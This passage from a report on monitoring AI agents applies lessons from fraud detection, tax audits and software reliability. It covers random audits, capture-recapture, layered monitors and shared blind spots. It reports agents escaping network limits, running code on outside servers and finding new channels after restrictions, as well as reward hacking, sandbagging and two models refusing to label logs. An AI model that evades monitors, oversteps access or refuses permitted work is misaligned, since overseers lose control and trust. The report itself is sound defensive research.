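Sorting sessions by access instead of by suspicion avoids that problem. In the example with a million sessions, a company could put a monitor with 20% overhead on all 4,000 sensitive sessions and add only 0.08% to its total computing, assuming sessions of similar size. That would raise coverage of those sessions from 75% to 100%. But the company has to know which sessions are sensitive, and a session that starts with harmless permissions may gain others later.

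Recording everything an agent does is also expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose AI agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. They argue that storing every step would be impractical and that some of the data belongs to other companies that don't share it. Computer security teams handled a similar problem by logging only a sample of network traffic, such as one in every 1,000 packets. This works well for harm that involves a lot of traffic. The log has a 99% chance of including at least one packet from a theft that takes 5,000 packets, but only a 0.1% chance of including an attack that fits in a single packet.

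Human attention is probably harder to expand than computing. If a monitor raises a false alarm in one session out of 1,000, checking a million sessions a week produces about 1,000 false alarms. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes 250 hours, which is full-time work for more than six people who may never see a real attack. Extending a monitor to more activity without adding reviewers can therefore make things worse, because the extra alarms take time away from those that staff were already struggling to read. Srikumar and Nguyen put burnout at 71% of staff in security operations centers, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day.

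Privacy is a bigger obstacle to monitoring customers' agents than to monitoring a developer's own. A developer can read what its internal agents do, subject to its own rules on confidential work, but a hospital or law firm may refuse to let an AI company keep any of its data. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reports on a system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, which means the company doesn't store what customers send or receive. This allows monitoring as the activity happens, but the text can't be checked again later with a better monitor.

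In an inventory, limiting what agents can do and monitoring them complement each other. Some people prefer limits to monitoring, but Srikumar and Nguyen argue that limits work only against failures someone has predicted, and that monitoring is for the rest. Removing a tool that an agent doesn't need also removes a row from the table, so the company no longer has to record and review that channel. A company with many empty cells should probably ask which channels its agents need before it buys more monitoring.

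### Checking the claims from outside

All the coverage figures above depend on the company's own records or on records it chose to share. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

Evaluators could check coverage by running agent activity through the live system, reading the rules that decide which monitor gets which traffic, and comparing sample transcripts with what the monitors reviewed. They could also ask how the company decided what to count as total activity when calculating coverage. An outsider who can only send questions to a finished model can't do any of this.

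Evaluators have run at least three early trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research ran two more trials at OpenAI. In one, as Constantin reports, each organization sent a researcher for three weeks to test the company's monitoring system. The two researchers could read internal code and interviewed about a dozen staff, and their work produced the estimates of 99.2% and 75% to 94%.

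In the other, the two groups investigated what agents had done during the Hugging Face incident. They planned to spend two days on site and needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyze. AI agents did much of the work, but they were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. The evaluators also had no direct access to some of the infrastructure data and couldn't question the model involved.

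All three trials produced findings that outsiders could not easily have made, but the trials were small. Checking coverage across a whole company would be a much larger job, and the results would soon be out of date because developers change their monitoring all the time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents. Evaluators would control the text of the reports. Developers could remove sensitive details, but the evaluators would state whether the removals affected the conclusions.

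The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic plans to have several organizations track its published measures, including the one on oversight of agents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also announces plans for an independent review by METR of incidents in which Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behavior, wants outsiders to examine training runs as well, including intermediate versions of the model and the developer's response to warning signs. Evaluators who test only the finished model would miss those.

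Developers have reason to hesitate over giving evaluators access, since evaluators could learn trade secrets and a court might order them to hand over what they found. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests supervised access and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. It notes that some American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. It also concedes that much of the risk to a company's reputation is unavoidable, because the assessments are meant to find problems.

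While participation is voluntary, a developer that lets evaluators in takes a risk that its competitors can avoid. Letting developers withdraw before the findings come out could make hosting evaluators more attractive. But it would make coverage figures less useful for comparing companies, since those with the worst coverage would have the most reason to withdraw.

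## Estimating what the monitor misses

A company may know exactly how much activity its monitor reviews without knowing how much harm the monitor misses. Staff usually investigate only flagged cases, so they learn which flags were right but very little about everything else. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 100,000 payments, and 95 of those are fraudulent. If it missed another 900 fraudulent payments, it caught less than 10% of the fraud. It would still look excellent, because 95% of its flags were right and it classified 99.1% of all payments correctly.

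Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. Courts want to predict which defendants would miss their trial or commit another crime, but they can observe this only for the defendants they release. Doctors have a version called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. If only patients with a worrying result on a first test get the definitive test, nobody counts the sick patients whom the first test missed.

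Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels from flagged cases alone, however many there are, can't put a useful limit on what a filter misses. The flagged cases can look the same whether the unflagged cases are all harmless or all harmful, so a method that uses only flagged cases must give the same limit either way. For that limit to hold when the unflagged cases are all harmful, it must be high enough to include every one of them.

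### How a random audit works

Staff can estimate how many harmful cases a monitor misses by thoroughly reviewing a random sample of the cases it did not flag. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 cases out of 100,000. Staff review all 1,000 and find that 200 are harmful. They also review a random 990 of the 99,000 unflagged cases and find 2 harmful ones. Because they sampled one in 100 unflagged cases, they estimate that the monitor missed 200 harmful cases and caught 50% of the harmful cases overall.

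An estimate based on two cases is imprecise. One more harmful case in the sample would have raised the estimate to 300 missed cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 24 to 720 missed cases, so the monitor caught between 22% and 89% of the harm.

Even if none of the 990 sampled cases were harmful, the monitor could still have missed some. If a share p of the unflagged cases is harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding none therefore gives 95% confidence that the harmful share is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Here that limit is 3/990 of the 99,000 unflagged cases, or 300 cases, so the monitor might have caught only 40% of the harmful cases.

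| Unflagged cases reviewed | Harmful cases found | Estimated missed | Plausible range | Share of harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 2 | 200 | 24 to 720 | 22% to 89% |
| 9,900 | 20 | 200 | 120 to 310 | 39% to 62% |
| 990 | 0 | 0 | Up to 300 | At least 40% |
| 9,900 | 0 | 0 | Up to 30 | At least 87% |

In this example, even a missed-harm rate of 0.3% would mean that the monitor missed more harm than it caught. The rate has to be compared with how common harm is.

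Clever sampling doesn't remove the need for large audits. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that when there are no missed cases, any valid audit must still review on the order of N/m of the N unflagged cases to rule out m misses, even if the auditor chooses each case based on the previous ones. They also warn against using the same audit twice. If staff use the two missed cases to improve the monitor, they need a fresh sample to test the new version, because it will do well on the cases that shaped it.

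The arithmetic also assumes that reviewers recognize every harmful case they review. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects whenever a drug trial reports none. If reviewers recognize only half of the harmful cases, the limit of 300 becomes 600. Mislabeling harmless cases also matters when harm is rare. Reviewers who wrongly label one harmless case in 1,000 as harmful will produce about one false finding in 990 reviews, which adds 100 to the estimate.

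Random audits, like sampled network logs, measure frequent failures well but are poor at finding a single disaster. Auditing the most dangerous activity separately helps. In the earlier example, 4,000 of a million agent sessions had sensitive access. If an audit of 1,000 sensitive sessions found no harm, the upper limit would be about 12 harmful sessions among those 4,000. If the 1,000 reviews were instead spread over all million sessions and found no harm, the upper limit would be about 3,000.

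### The cost in reviewers' time

Every random review takes time that staff could have spent on a suspicious case. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on 12 million card transactions, assuming investigators could check 100 a day. When 5 of the 100 checks went to randomly chosen transactions, the system caught significantly less fraud than when all 100 went to the riskiest. This is to be expected, because only about 0.2% of the transactions were fraudulent. At that rate, five random checks a day find about one fraud every 100 days.

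But the experiment scored each method only on how well it detected fraud, not on whether it learned how much fraud it missed. The best-scoring method assumed that 1,000 random transactions a day were genuine and trained on them without checking. This shortcut is sensible for training because the assumption is nearly always right, but it is useless for an audit, which is meant to count the rare exceptions.

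*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) treats audits as the evidence a company needs before it lets software approve or block payments without a person. Too few audits delay automation, and too many overload the reviewers it was supposed to relieve. In one test with simulated audits, software could handle 84.4% of cases on its own, but staff still had to review 24.1% of all cases because audits added to the 15.6% that the software left to them. Deng also proves that old audits can't establish today's risk without an assumption about how fast the risk changes.

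### Random tax audits

The US tax authority, the IRS, has used random audits to estimate unpaid tax since tax year 2001. Its examiners check a random sample of individual returns, including returns that gave no cause for suspicion. The results depend heavily on whether somebody else, such as an employer, also reports the income:

| Type of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Others report it and withhold tax, as with wages | 1% |
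| Others report it but don't withhold tax | 6% |
| Others report little or none of it, as with the income of sole proprietors | 55% |

These figures are in the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), but they come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016. The projections assume that taxpayers still behave the same way. Johnson, who used to run the research program behind the estimates, says in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the update due in fall 2025 is late.

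Reporting explains only part of the gap between 1% and 55%. Sole proprietors have more complicated accounts than employees and probably make more honest mistakes, which the IRS can't reliably separate from cheating. But an employee who understates a salary contradicts a form the IRS already has, and a gap this large is hard to explain without that second record.

The IRS also tries to correct for what its auditors miss. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the IRS compares how much different examiners find and estimates what the best examiner would have found. This correction raises the estimate of tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so nearly half of the total is money that no auditor found. For sole proprietors, it raises the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion.

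The correction can be too high if the apparently best examiners see violations where there are none, or too low if some kinds of cheating escape every examiner. The IRS has some evidence of the latter from a pilot in which two groups of examiners independently assessed returns with incomes above $30 million. The specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally found different problems than the examiners who normally do the random audits did.

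Tight budgets have shrunk the sample from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000 a year. That makes the correction harder, because an examiner generally has to audit at least 15 returns with the same kind of income before the IRS can judge how much that examiner misses. The IRS is also testing machine learning to choose more informative returns for the sample. This needn't bias the estimate if every return has some chance of selection and the IRS knows that chance. GAO found that the IRS hadn't finished documenting how these models work.

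### Letting suspicious payments through

Payment companies often don't learn whether the payments they blocked were fraudulent. Stripe dealt with this by letting a small random share of suspicious payments go through.

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about Stripe's method, gives an example with made-up numbers. A model scores a million payments and marks 100,000 of them for blocking. The company lets a random 5% of those through, or 5,000 payments, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 that were marked for blocking, so about 80,000 of the marked payments were fraudulent and about 20,000 came from genuine customers. Cardholders report another 10,000 frauds among the payments the model approved. The model therefore caught about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

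To learn this, the company has to let through 4,000 frauds that it could have stopped, which would cost $400,000 if they averaged $100 each. Stripe reduced the cost by letting through more of the borderline payments and very few of those with the highest scores. Each released payment then has to be weighted by the inverse of its chance of release, so a payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000 payments. This cheaper design made the estimates less reliable. Manapat reports that they jumped whenever one of the heavily weighted payments entered or left the 90-day window.

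The random choice should also be made once for a customer's whole checkout session. A fraudster whose card is refused may try it ten times in a row, and counting those attempts as ten separate cases would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

Not running the experiment can also cause problems when the model is retrained. Manapat describes a fraud model that did much worse when the team retrained it a year later with the same method. The main cause was that the old model had blocked so much fraud that the new one had few examples to learn from, though fraudsters had also changed their behavior somewhat.

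This approach is defensible for card payments because the loss on each payment has a ceiling, and the company can repay whoever bears it and set a monthly budget for such losses. But a court can't release a random share of the defendants it considers dangerous, and an AI company shouldn't let an agent delete its only backups to find out whether an alert was right. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that high stakes make careful evaluation both essential and harder to do.

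With AI agents, reviewers can often check more safely whether the monitor was right, by studying the blocked command or running it on an isolated copy of the system where it can't do damage. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged actions also creates no new danger, because the agent has already carried them out. These reviews take staff time and involve some loss of privacy.

A company could also skip the experiment and fill in the missing outcomes with the monitor's estimates of how likely each case is to be harmful. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation*, tested a correction of this kind for outcomes that arrive late. It recovered the share of harm caught in some real datasets, but only partly corrected other measures. The correction is only as accurate as the monitor's probabilities. If an adversary has found a disguise that the monitor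 assigns zero probability of harm, the estimate of missed harm will leave out those attacks too.

### Activity that nobody recorded

An auditor can sample only what is on a list. The IRS samples filed returns, so its audits can't find people who never filed, and it estimates their unpaid tax from other records. Similarly, an audit of agent transcripts will miss any session that left no transcript, however large the sample. At OpenAI, such an audit would have missed the estimated 10% of agent activity that was missing from the transcripts. A coverage inventory can show which channels keep no record, but finding out what happened in them requires another source of information.

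One way to estimate what a monitor misses is to compare its totals with those in a record that somebody keeps for another purpose and that the agent can't edit, such as a cloud provider's bill or a network operator's log. The IRS can calculate most late or missing payments this way, without sampling, because it knows both what people reported owing and what they paid. An AI company might find that its computing bill shows 1,200,000 calls to a model while its transcripts account for only 1,080,000. The difference wouldn't prove that anything harmful happened, but investigators would know they had 120,000 calls to explain.

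Reconciliation fails when both records omit the same activity. When OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, the computing would not have appeared on OpenAI's bill. Outside reports can help in such cases, and Hugging Face's announcement came before OpenAI's own alert.

The absence of outside reports is harder to interpret. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents say they have had no burglary with one where only 10% have answered. Burglary is probably rare in the first city but could be common in the second. An AI company that has received no complaints should therefore ask how many people would have noticed if its agents had harmed them, and how many of those would have known whom to tell.

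When activity leaves no usable record anywhere, estimates of it are very uncertain. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026), for example, puts annual losses from federal tax fraud at $116 billion to $304 billion. The estimate combines data on known cases with simulations of potential fraud, including tax evasion in businesses that deliberately hide from the government.

### Comparing two incomplete sources

Capture-recapture uses two incomplete sources to estimate how many cases both missed. Biologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

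Suppose a monitor finds 40 harmful cases in a month, customers report 30, and 20 cases are on both lists. Customers reported 20 of the monitor's 40 cases, so they seem to notice about half of all harmful cases. If their 30 reports are half of the total, the total is 60:

N = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 50 different cases, which leaves about 10 that nobody found. With chance variation alone, the total could be anywhere from about 50 to 70.

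This calculation assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. That is often false, because the monitor and the customers may both notice crude attacks and miss subtle ones. If there were another 100 subtle attacks that neither could detect, the lists would still contain 40 and 30 cases with 20 in common, and the estimate would still be 60, but the true number would be 160. For the same reason, OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with what employees flagged on their own can't show that the monitor misses nothing.

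The formula can also overestimate the total. If the monitor mostly watches card payments and customers mostly report bad transfers, few cases will be on both lists. With an overlap of 5 instead of 20, the formula gives 240 cases, even if the two sources together have found nearly all of them. The overlap also shrinks when the monitor blocks a payment before the customer has anything to report. The IRS pilot is hard to interpret for this reason. The two groups of examiners may have found different problems because there were many more to find, or because each group looked for the problems it knew best.

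Using a random audit of all activity, flagged and unflagged, as one of the two sources largely avoids the problem, because chance decides which cases the auditors see. If they find 30 harmful cases and the monitor had flagged 20 of them, the monitor's detection rate is about 67%. But the auditors shouldn't know which cases the monitor flagged, or they will look harder at those. Even then, the estimate leaves out any harm the auditors can't recognize.

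## How layers of monitoring combine

Overlap between two sources can distort an estimate of missed harm. It also affects how much protection a second monitor adds, because the second can't catch what the first misses if both miss the same attacks. The protection also depends on how the company connects the two monitors.

### Parallel and serial layers

With parallel layers, every monitor reviews the activity and any of them can raise an alarm. With serial layers, each monitor passes on only the cases it finds suspicious, and people hear about a case only if it gets through them all. Suppose one monitor has a detection rate of 0.8 and another 0.7, and their misses are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. An attack escapes parallel layers only if both miss it, but it escapes serial layers if either does:

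Parallel: 1 − (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.94

Serial: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

The same two monitors catch 94% of attacks in parallel and 56% in series. Longer serial chains can miss many attacks even when no layer is obviously weak. If five layers each forward 90% of the attacks they receive, the chain catches only 59%, although each layer would do well when tested alone.

In practice, layers rarely miss attacks independently. A shared blind spot is harmful activity that several layers miss for the same reason, such as an attack that leaves no trace in the records they all read. If 10% of attacks fall in a shared blind spot, and two parallel layers independently catch 80% and 70% of the rest, together they catch 0.9 × 0.94, or 84.6%, of all attacks. Adding a third monitor that reads the same records and detects 90% of the visible attacks raises the total only to 89.5%, because it also misses the 10% in the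 blind spot. A monitor that reads different records and catches half of the attacks both inside and outside the blind spot would instead raise the total from 84.6% to 92.3%.

Shared misses hurt serial layers less than parallel ones. Suppose the monitors still catch 80% and 70% of attacks, but the weaker one misses every attack that the stronger one misses. Parallel layers then catch 80%, no better than the stronger monitor alone. Serial layers catch 70%, up from 56%, because the stronger monitor now catches every attack that the weaker one catches. A good serial filter flags the same attacks as the layer before it but different harmless activity.

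### Why companies filter alerts anyway

Serial filters exist because real attacks are rare. The earlier monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate raised about 1,000 false alarms in a million sessions. If 10 of those sessions are harmful and its detection rate is 0.8, it also flags 8 real attacks. Suppose the second monitor would raise another 1,000 false alarms if it ran on everything, but would dismiss 95% of the first monitor's false alarms if it ran only on flagged sessions. At 15 minutes per alert, the choice looks like this:

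| Arrangement | Real attacks flagged | False alarms | Hours to review everything | Attacks found in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 8 | 1,000 | 252 | 1.3 |
| Parallel | 9.4 | 2,000 | 502 | 0.7 |
| Serial | 5.6 | 50 | 14 | 5.6 |

The last column is for one full-time reviewer who takes alerts in random order and recognizes every attack. That reviewer finds the most attacks with the arrangement that raises the fewest alerts. A team of 13 could read every alert and would do best with parallel layers. Reviewers can also start with the highest-scoring alerts, but the score then acts as another serial filter.

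Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested current models on agent transcripts that METR's reviewers had labeled by hand. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score, and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. On a million sessions, that rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behavior is, but that the models they tested don't look feasible when catching nearly every case is very important. The sandbagging result may not apply to real agents, because researchers typically produced those cases by instructing a model to sabotage its task.

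Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs. A different prompt might have solved this, but a company that replaces its reviewing model with a newer one should check that the monitoring layer still works.

Later layers of monitoring can't restore what an earlier layer lost. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (2026) describes a benchmark of six checks on records that a language model had extracted. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not make the output more accurate, and the quality of the first extraction limited how many good records the pipeline could produce. The benchmark tested data quality, not resistance to attacks, but a monitoring pipeline has the same limit.

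### What OpenAI's layers read

OpenAI numbers the automated layers of its internal monitoring from 0 to 3, followed by a human response.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which score the numbers a model computes as it works. They could flag an agent even when its written reasoning looks innocent. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) offers some support for this. It reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes detect it in real time. Layer 1 is a model that reviews a transcript of the agent's actions, often along with the agent's written reasoning.

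Layer 2 is an investigative agent and Layer 3 is an automated investigation. As their names suggest, both look further into a suspicious case, presumably by comparing the transcript with other sessions and logs. The people who respond see what the investigation has gathered and can ask for more.

The first two layers therefore use different evidence, while the later ones gather more evidence about fewer cases. If the first two run in series, with the reviewer reading only what a probe has flagged, an attack has to trigger both to be caught. If they run in parallel, with the reviewer still reading nearly all coding traffic, as OpenAI's earlier monitor did, the reviewer can catch an attack that the probes miss, and only the investigation stages are serial.

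All this evidence comes from the agent's own session. The whole system therefore misses any session that never reaches the probes or the reviewer, and any that looks harmless inside the company but does its damage elsewhere. This makes identity logs useful as a separate layer, and the alert that prompted OpenAI's investigation in July came from them. One lesson in OpenAI's technical report is that security controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be independent of one another.

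Layers that use language models to read the same text may also be misled by the same explanation. METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the Hugging Face transcripts and found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. If Layers 1 and 2 share that tendency, a plausible excuse could get an agent's actions past both. Instructing Layer 2's model to judge the actions before it reads the agent's explanation might help.

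Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use probes as the first layer of monitoring, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers. The probes check activity and escalate suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes use all of a model's internal layers and evaluate a user's request together with the answer. Google DeepMind's use one middle layer and evaluate only the request, so they cannot detect when a harmless-looking request gets a harmful answer. Both systems monitor for misuse by customers, and neither addresses a model that learns during training to evade its probes.

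### What a bank's layers read

A bank's layers draw on a wider range of evidence, partly because a payment involves several parties. The table traces two kinds of fraud through five typical layers.

| Layer | Evidence | Thief with a stolen password | Customer tricked into paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Password, one-time code | Fails if the thief lacks the code | Looks normal |
| Device | Phone or computer, location | New device | Looks normal |
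| Payment | Amount, timing, past behavior | Often unusual | Sometimes unusual |
| Recipient account | Name, age, earlier complaints | May be suspicious | May be suspicious |
| Customer report | What the customer notices | Often within days | Sometimes years later |

All five of the bank's layers have a chance to detect the thief, but only three can help against the scam. The login and device checks both miss it because the real customer is using their usual phone, and one of the other three layers usually works after the money has gone. Counting layers would therefore overstate the bank's protection against the scam.

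The recipient check is valuable because its evidence comes from outside the customer's session. A scammer who has persuaded the customer to lie about a payment's purpose still needs an account to receive the money, and the bank that holds that account may already have complaints about it. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is evidence from the system the agent acted on, such as a code repository's own history or a report from another company.

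### Do separately built monitors fail separately?

Software engineers faced this question long before AI companies did. In N-version programming, introduced in 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The majority should usually be right if the teams make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, without working together. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would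 predict.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse these critics of making inaccurate statements about it, and point out that it examined only one aspect of the method, whether the versions fail independently. Several versions can still be better than one when their failures overlap, but multiplying their failure rates then understates how often they fail together.

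Programs that share no code can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Monitors can likewise miss the same attacks, even if the teams that built them had no contact. Suppose half of all attacks are easy and each of two monitors misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 45%. Each monitor then misses 25% of attacks overall. If their misses are independent within each half, 10.25% of attacks get past both monitors, compared with the 6.25% expected if their misses were independent across all attacks.

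Language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this again. A company could likewise have three models review each agent session and raise an alarm when at least two flag it. If each model caught 70% of attacks and flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions, and their errors were independent, this vote would catch 78% of attacks and raise only about 3 false alarms per million harmless sessions. The real false-alarm rate would be much higher, because a harmless session that looks odd to one model will probably look odd to the others.

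The largest measurement of shared errors among language models is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

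Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed with each other more than other models did. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. So buying the best model from each of two vendors may add less variety than a buyer would expect for the price. Stronger models have appeared since the 2025 study, and if the pattern has continued, their errors would now overlap more.

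An older test of shared errors, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that all 37 models got wrong. If each model had independently missed 70% of the questions, the expected number would have been about 0.02. Sometimes nearly all the models chose the same wrong answer, and in some of these cases the test itself was flawed. Agreement among monitors is similarly hard to interpret when they disagree with a label that may be wrong.

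The 60% figure covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it doesn't show what share of the attacks missed by one monitor a second would also miss. A monitor usually decides only whether to flag a session, so two monitors that miss the same attack have always given the same wrong answer. The more important measure is how often both are wrong. Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models, which is closer to monitoring. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A monitor that checks an agent's work might overlook errors for the same reason, particularly if the company built both from the same model.

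A company can measure overlap by testing its monitors on the same attacks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure. It takes the cases where at least one of two models is wrong, calculates the share where both give the same wrong answer, and compares this with the share their separate error rates would predict. In the earlier example with a 10% blind spot, the two monitors would miss 28% and 37% of all attacks. Out of 500 test attacks, 248 would be missed by at least one monitor and 77 by both, or 31% of the 248. If the monitors' errors were independent, the expected share would be 19%.

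This works only if the test includes attacks in the blind spot. If the staff who write the test attacks use the same records as the monitors, they may leave out the attacks that those records don't show. The measured overlap would then be 14%, as independence predicts, and the layers would look safer than they are.

Testing whether monitors fail independently is also impractical when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence for software that must almost never fail. If two monitors each miss one attack in 1,000 and are independent, both will miss one in a million, but checking this would take several million realistic test attacks, more than anyone will write. Today's monitors miss enough attacks for the test to be feasible, but a company that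 claims a tiny combined miss rate has probably multiplied the individual miss rates and assumed independence.

### Closing a channel instead of watching it

A company can avoid some of these problems by closing a channel or making it less useful for an attack, for example by removing a permission, setting a limit or adding a delay.

Removing a permission blocks an action without anyone having to recognize it as harmful, but it also blocks legitimate work that needs the permission. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent with no internet access whose task depended on online files. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible, but the agent kept looking for a solution and tried to get out through one of the few tools it had. Blocked tasks can therefore encourage the behavior that the block is meant to prevent, and a developer should look for such tasks before tightening access.

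Companies also tend to leave exceptions in their security rules. OpenAI says its network rules balanced security against usefulness, because some of its agents needed to browse or install software. The internal service that supplied the software became the agents' main route to the internet. OpenAI restricted that service on July 5 and 6, but by July 8 agents had found another way to exchange messages through it. Because an exception is an open channel, it should be listed in the coverage inventory and have its own monitor.

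Limits reduce what an attack can gain. In the earlier fraud example, a successful transfer earned the fraudster 80 and a detected attempt cost them 100, so the bank had to catch 44% of transfer fraud to make it unprofitable. If a cap reduces the gain to 25, catching 20% is enough. But the cap has to apply to the total over a period, or fraudsters will split their payments as Philippine importers split their shipments. Customers with a genuine reason to make a large payment will need another way to do so, which takes staff time and gives fraudsters something new to imitate.

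Delays give other layers time to work. If the system keeps deleted files for a day, they can be restored even if a monitor takes 20 minutes to catch the deletion. This takes only some extra storage, but delaying payments is more disruptive. If a bank holds 1,000 payments to new recipients overnight and 5 are scams, 995 customers wait so that the bank has a chance to stop the other 5. The delay helps only if someone reviews the payments or the victims realize what is happening.

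To compare closing a channel with watching it, a company needs rough figures for both. Let B be the monthly value of the channel's legitimate use, M the cost of monitoring, H the harm that attackers would do if nobody watched, and m the share of that harm the monitor fails to prevent. Closing the channel is better when

mH + M > B

If a channel's legitimate use is worth 10,000, monitoring it costs 3,000 and the monitor fails to prevent a fraction m = 20% of the harm H, closing the channel is worthwhile when H exceeds 35,000. This calculation overstates the benefit of closing if attackers will move to another channel, since part of H then reappears there. If the estimate of m ignores a blind spot that the monitoring layers share, the benefit is understated.

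Companies usually combine several kinds of safeguards. OpenAI says it contains models in isolated environments during research, relies on alignment tests and close monitoring when it uses the models internally, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them.

A closed channel is also easier to monitor. If no agent has a legitimate reason to scan the internal network, almost any scan is worth investigating, and the false alarms that overwhelm reviewers elsewhere mostly disappear. But someone still has to act on the alert. On June 27, OpenAI's responders traced a network scan to agents in a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

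## Drift, delayed labels and when to retrain

The detection rates in the examples so far show how well a monitor worked on the day it was tested. They usually fall afterwards, because ordinary activity changes and adversaries adapt. Retraining the monitor on recent cases can reverse some of the decline, but only once the company knows which of those cases were harmful. In card fraud, finding out often takes a week or more.

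### What can change

Let X stand for everything a monitor reads about a case, such as a payment's amount, time and recipient. P(X) describes how common each kind of case is, and P(harmful given X) is the chance that a case of that kind is harmful. Either can change while the other stays the same.

Suppose a bank processes 10,000 transfers a day of about £500 to new recipients, and 20 of them are scams. If a popular new savings app doubles both numbers, P(X) changes, but the risk of each transfer is still 0.2% and a model that learned this risk is still accurate. If the number of transfers stays at 10,000 but 200 of them are now scams, P(X) is the same, but the risk is ten times higher and the model's scores are far too low. This second kind of change, in the relation between what a monitor observes and what is harmful, is called concept drift.

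Large changes in the input distribution, P(X), can be harmless. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) found that 190 of the 428 features in a public dataset of 590,000 online card payments had shifted between the first and second halves of the data. Fraud models trained on the earlier data did not get consistently worse on the later data.

Faulty data can also look like drift. If a shop's system starts sending amounts in cents instead of dollars, every purchase there looks a hundred times larger. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that adapting the model to such a fault is a mistake, because the relation it should learn hasn't changed. The company should repair the feed instead of retraining the model.

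### When an adversary causes the drift

Customers change their habits whether or not anyone is monitoring them. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, distinguish this from adversarial drift, in which only the harmful cases change, in response to the defender's particular model. Adversaries have no reason to adopt a new method that the model catches just as easily, so they move toward methods it catches less easily.

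Retraining lets a model catch up with ordinary drift. When the drift is adversarial, attackers then try to get around the retrained model, so each update can also set off the next change. The spam filter that swung between two levels of performance is an example. A defender therefore can't assume that next month's attacks will resemble the ones the model has just learned.

### Waiting for labels

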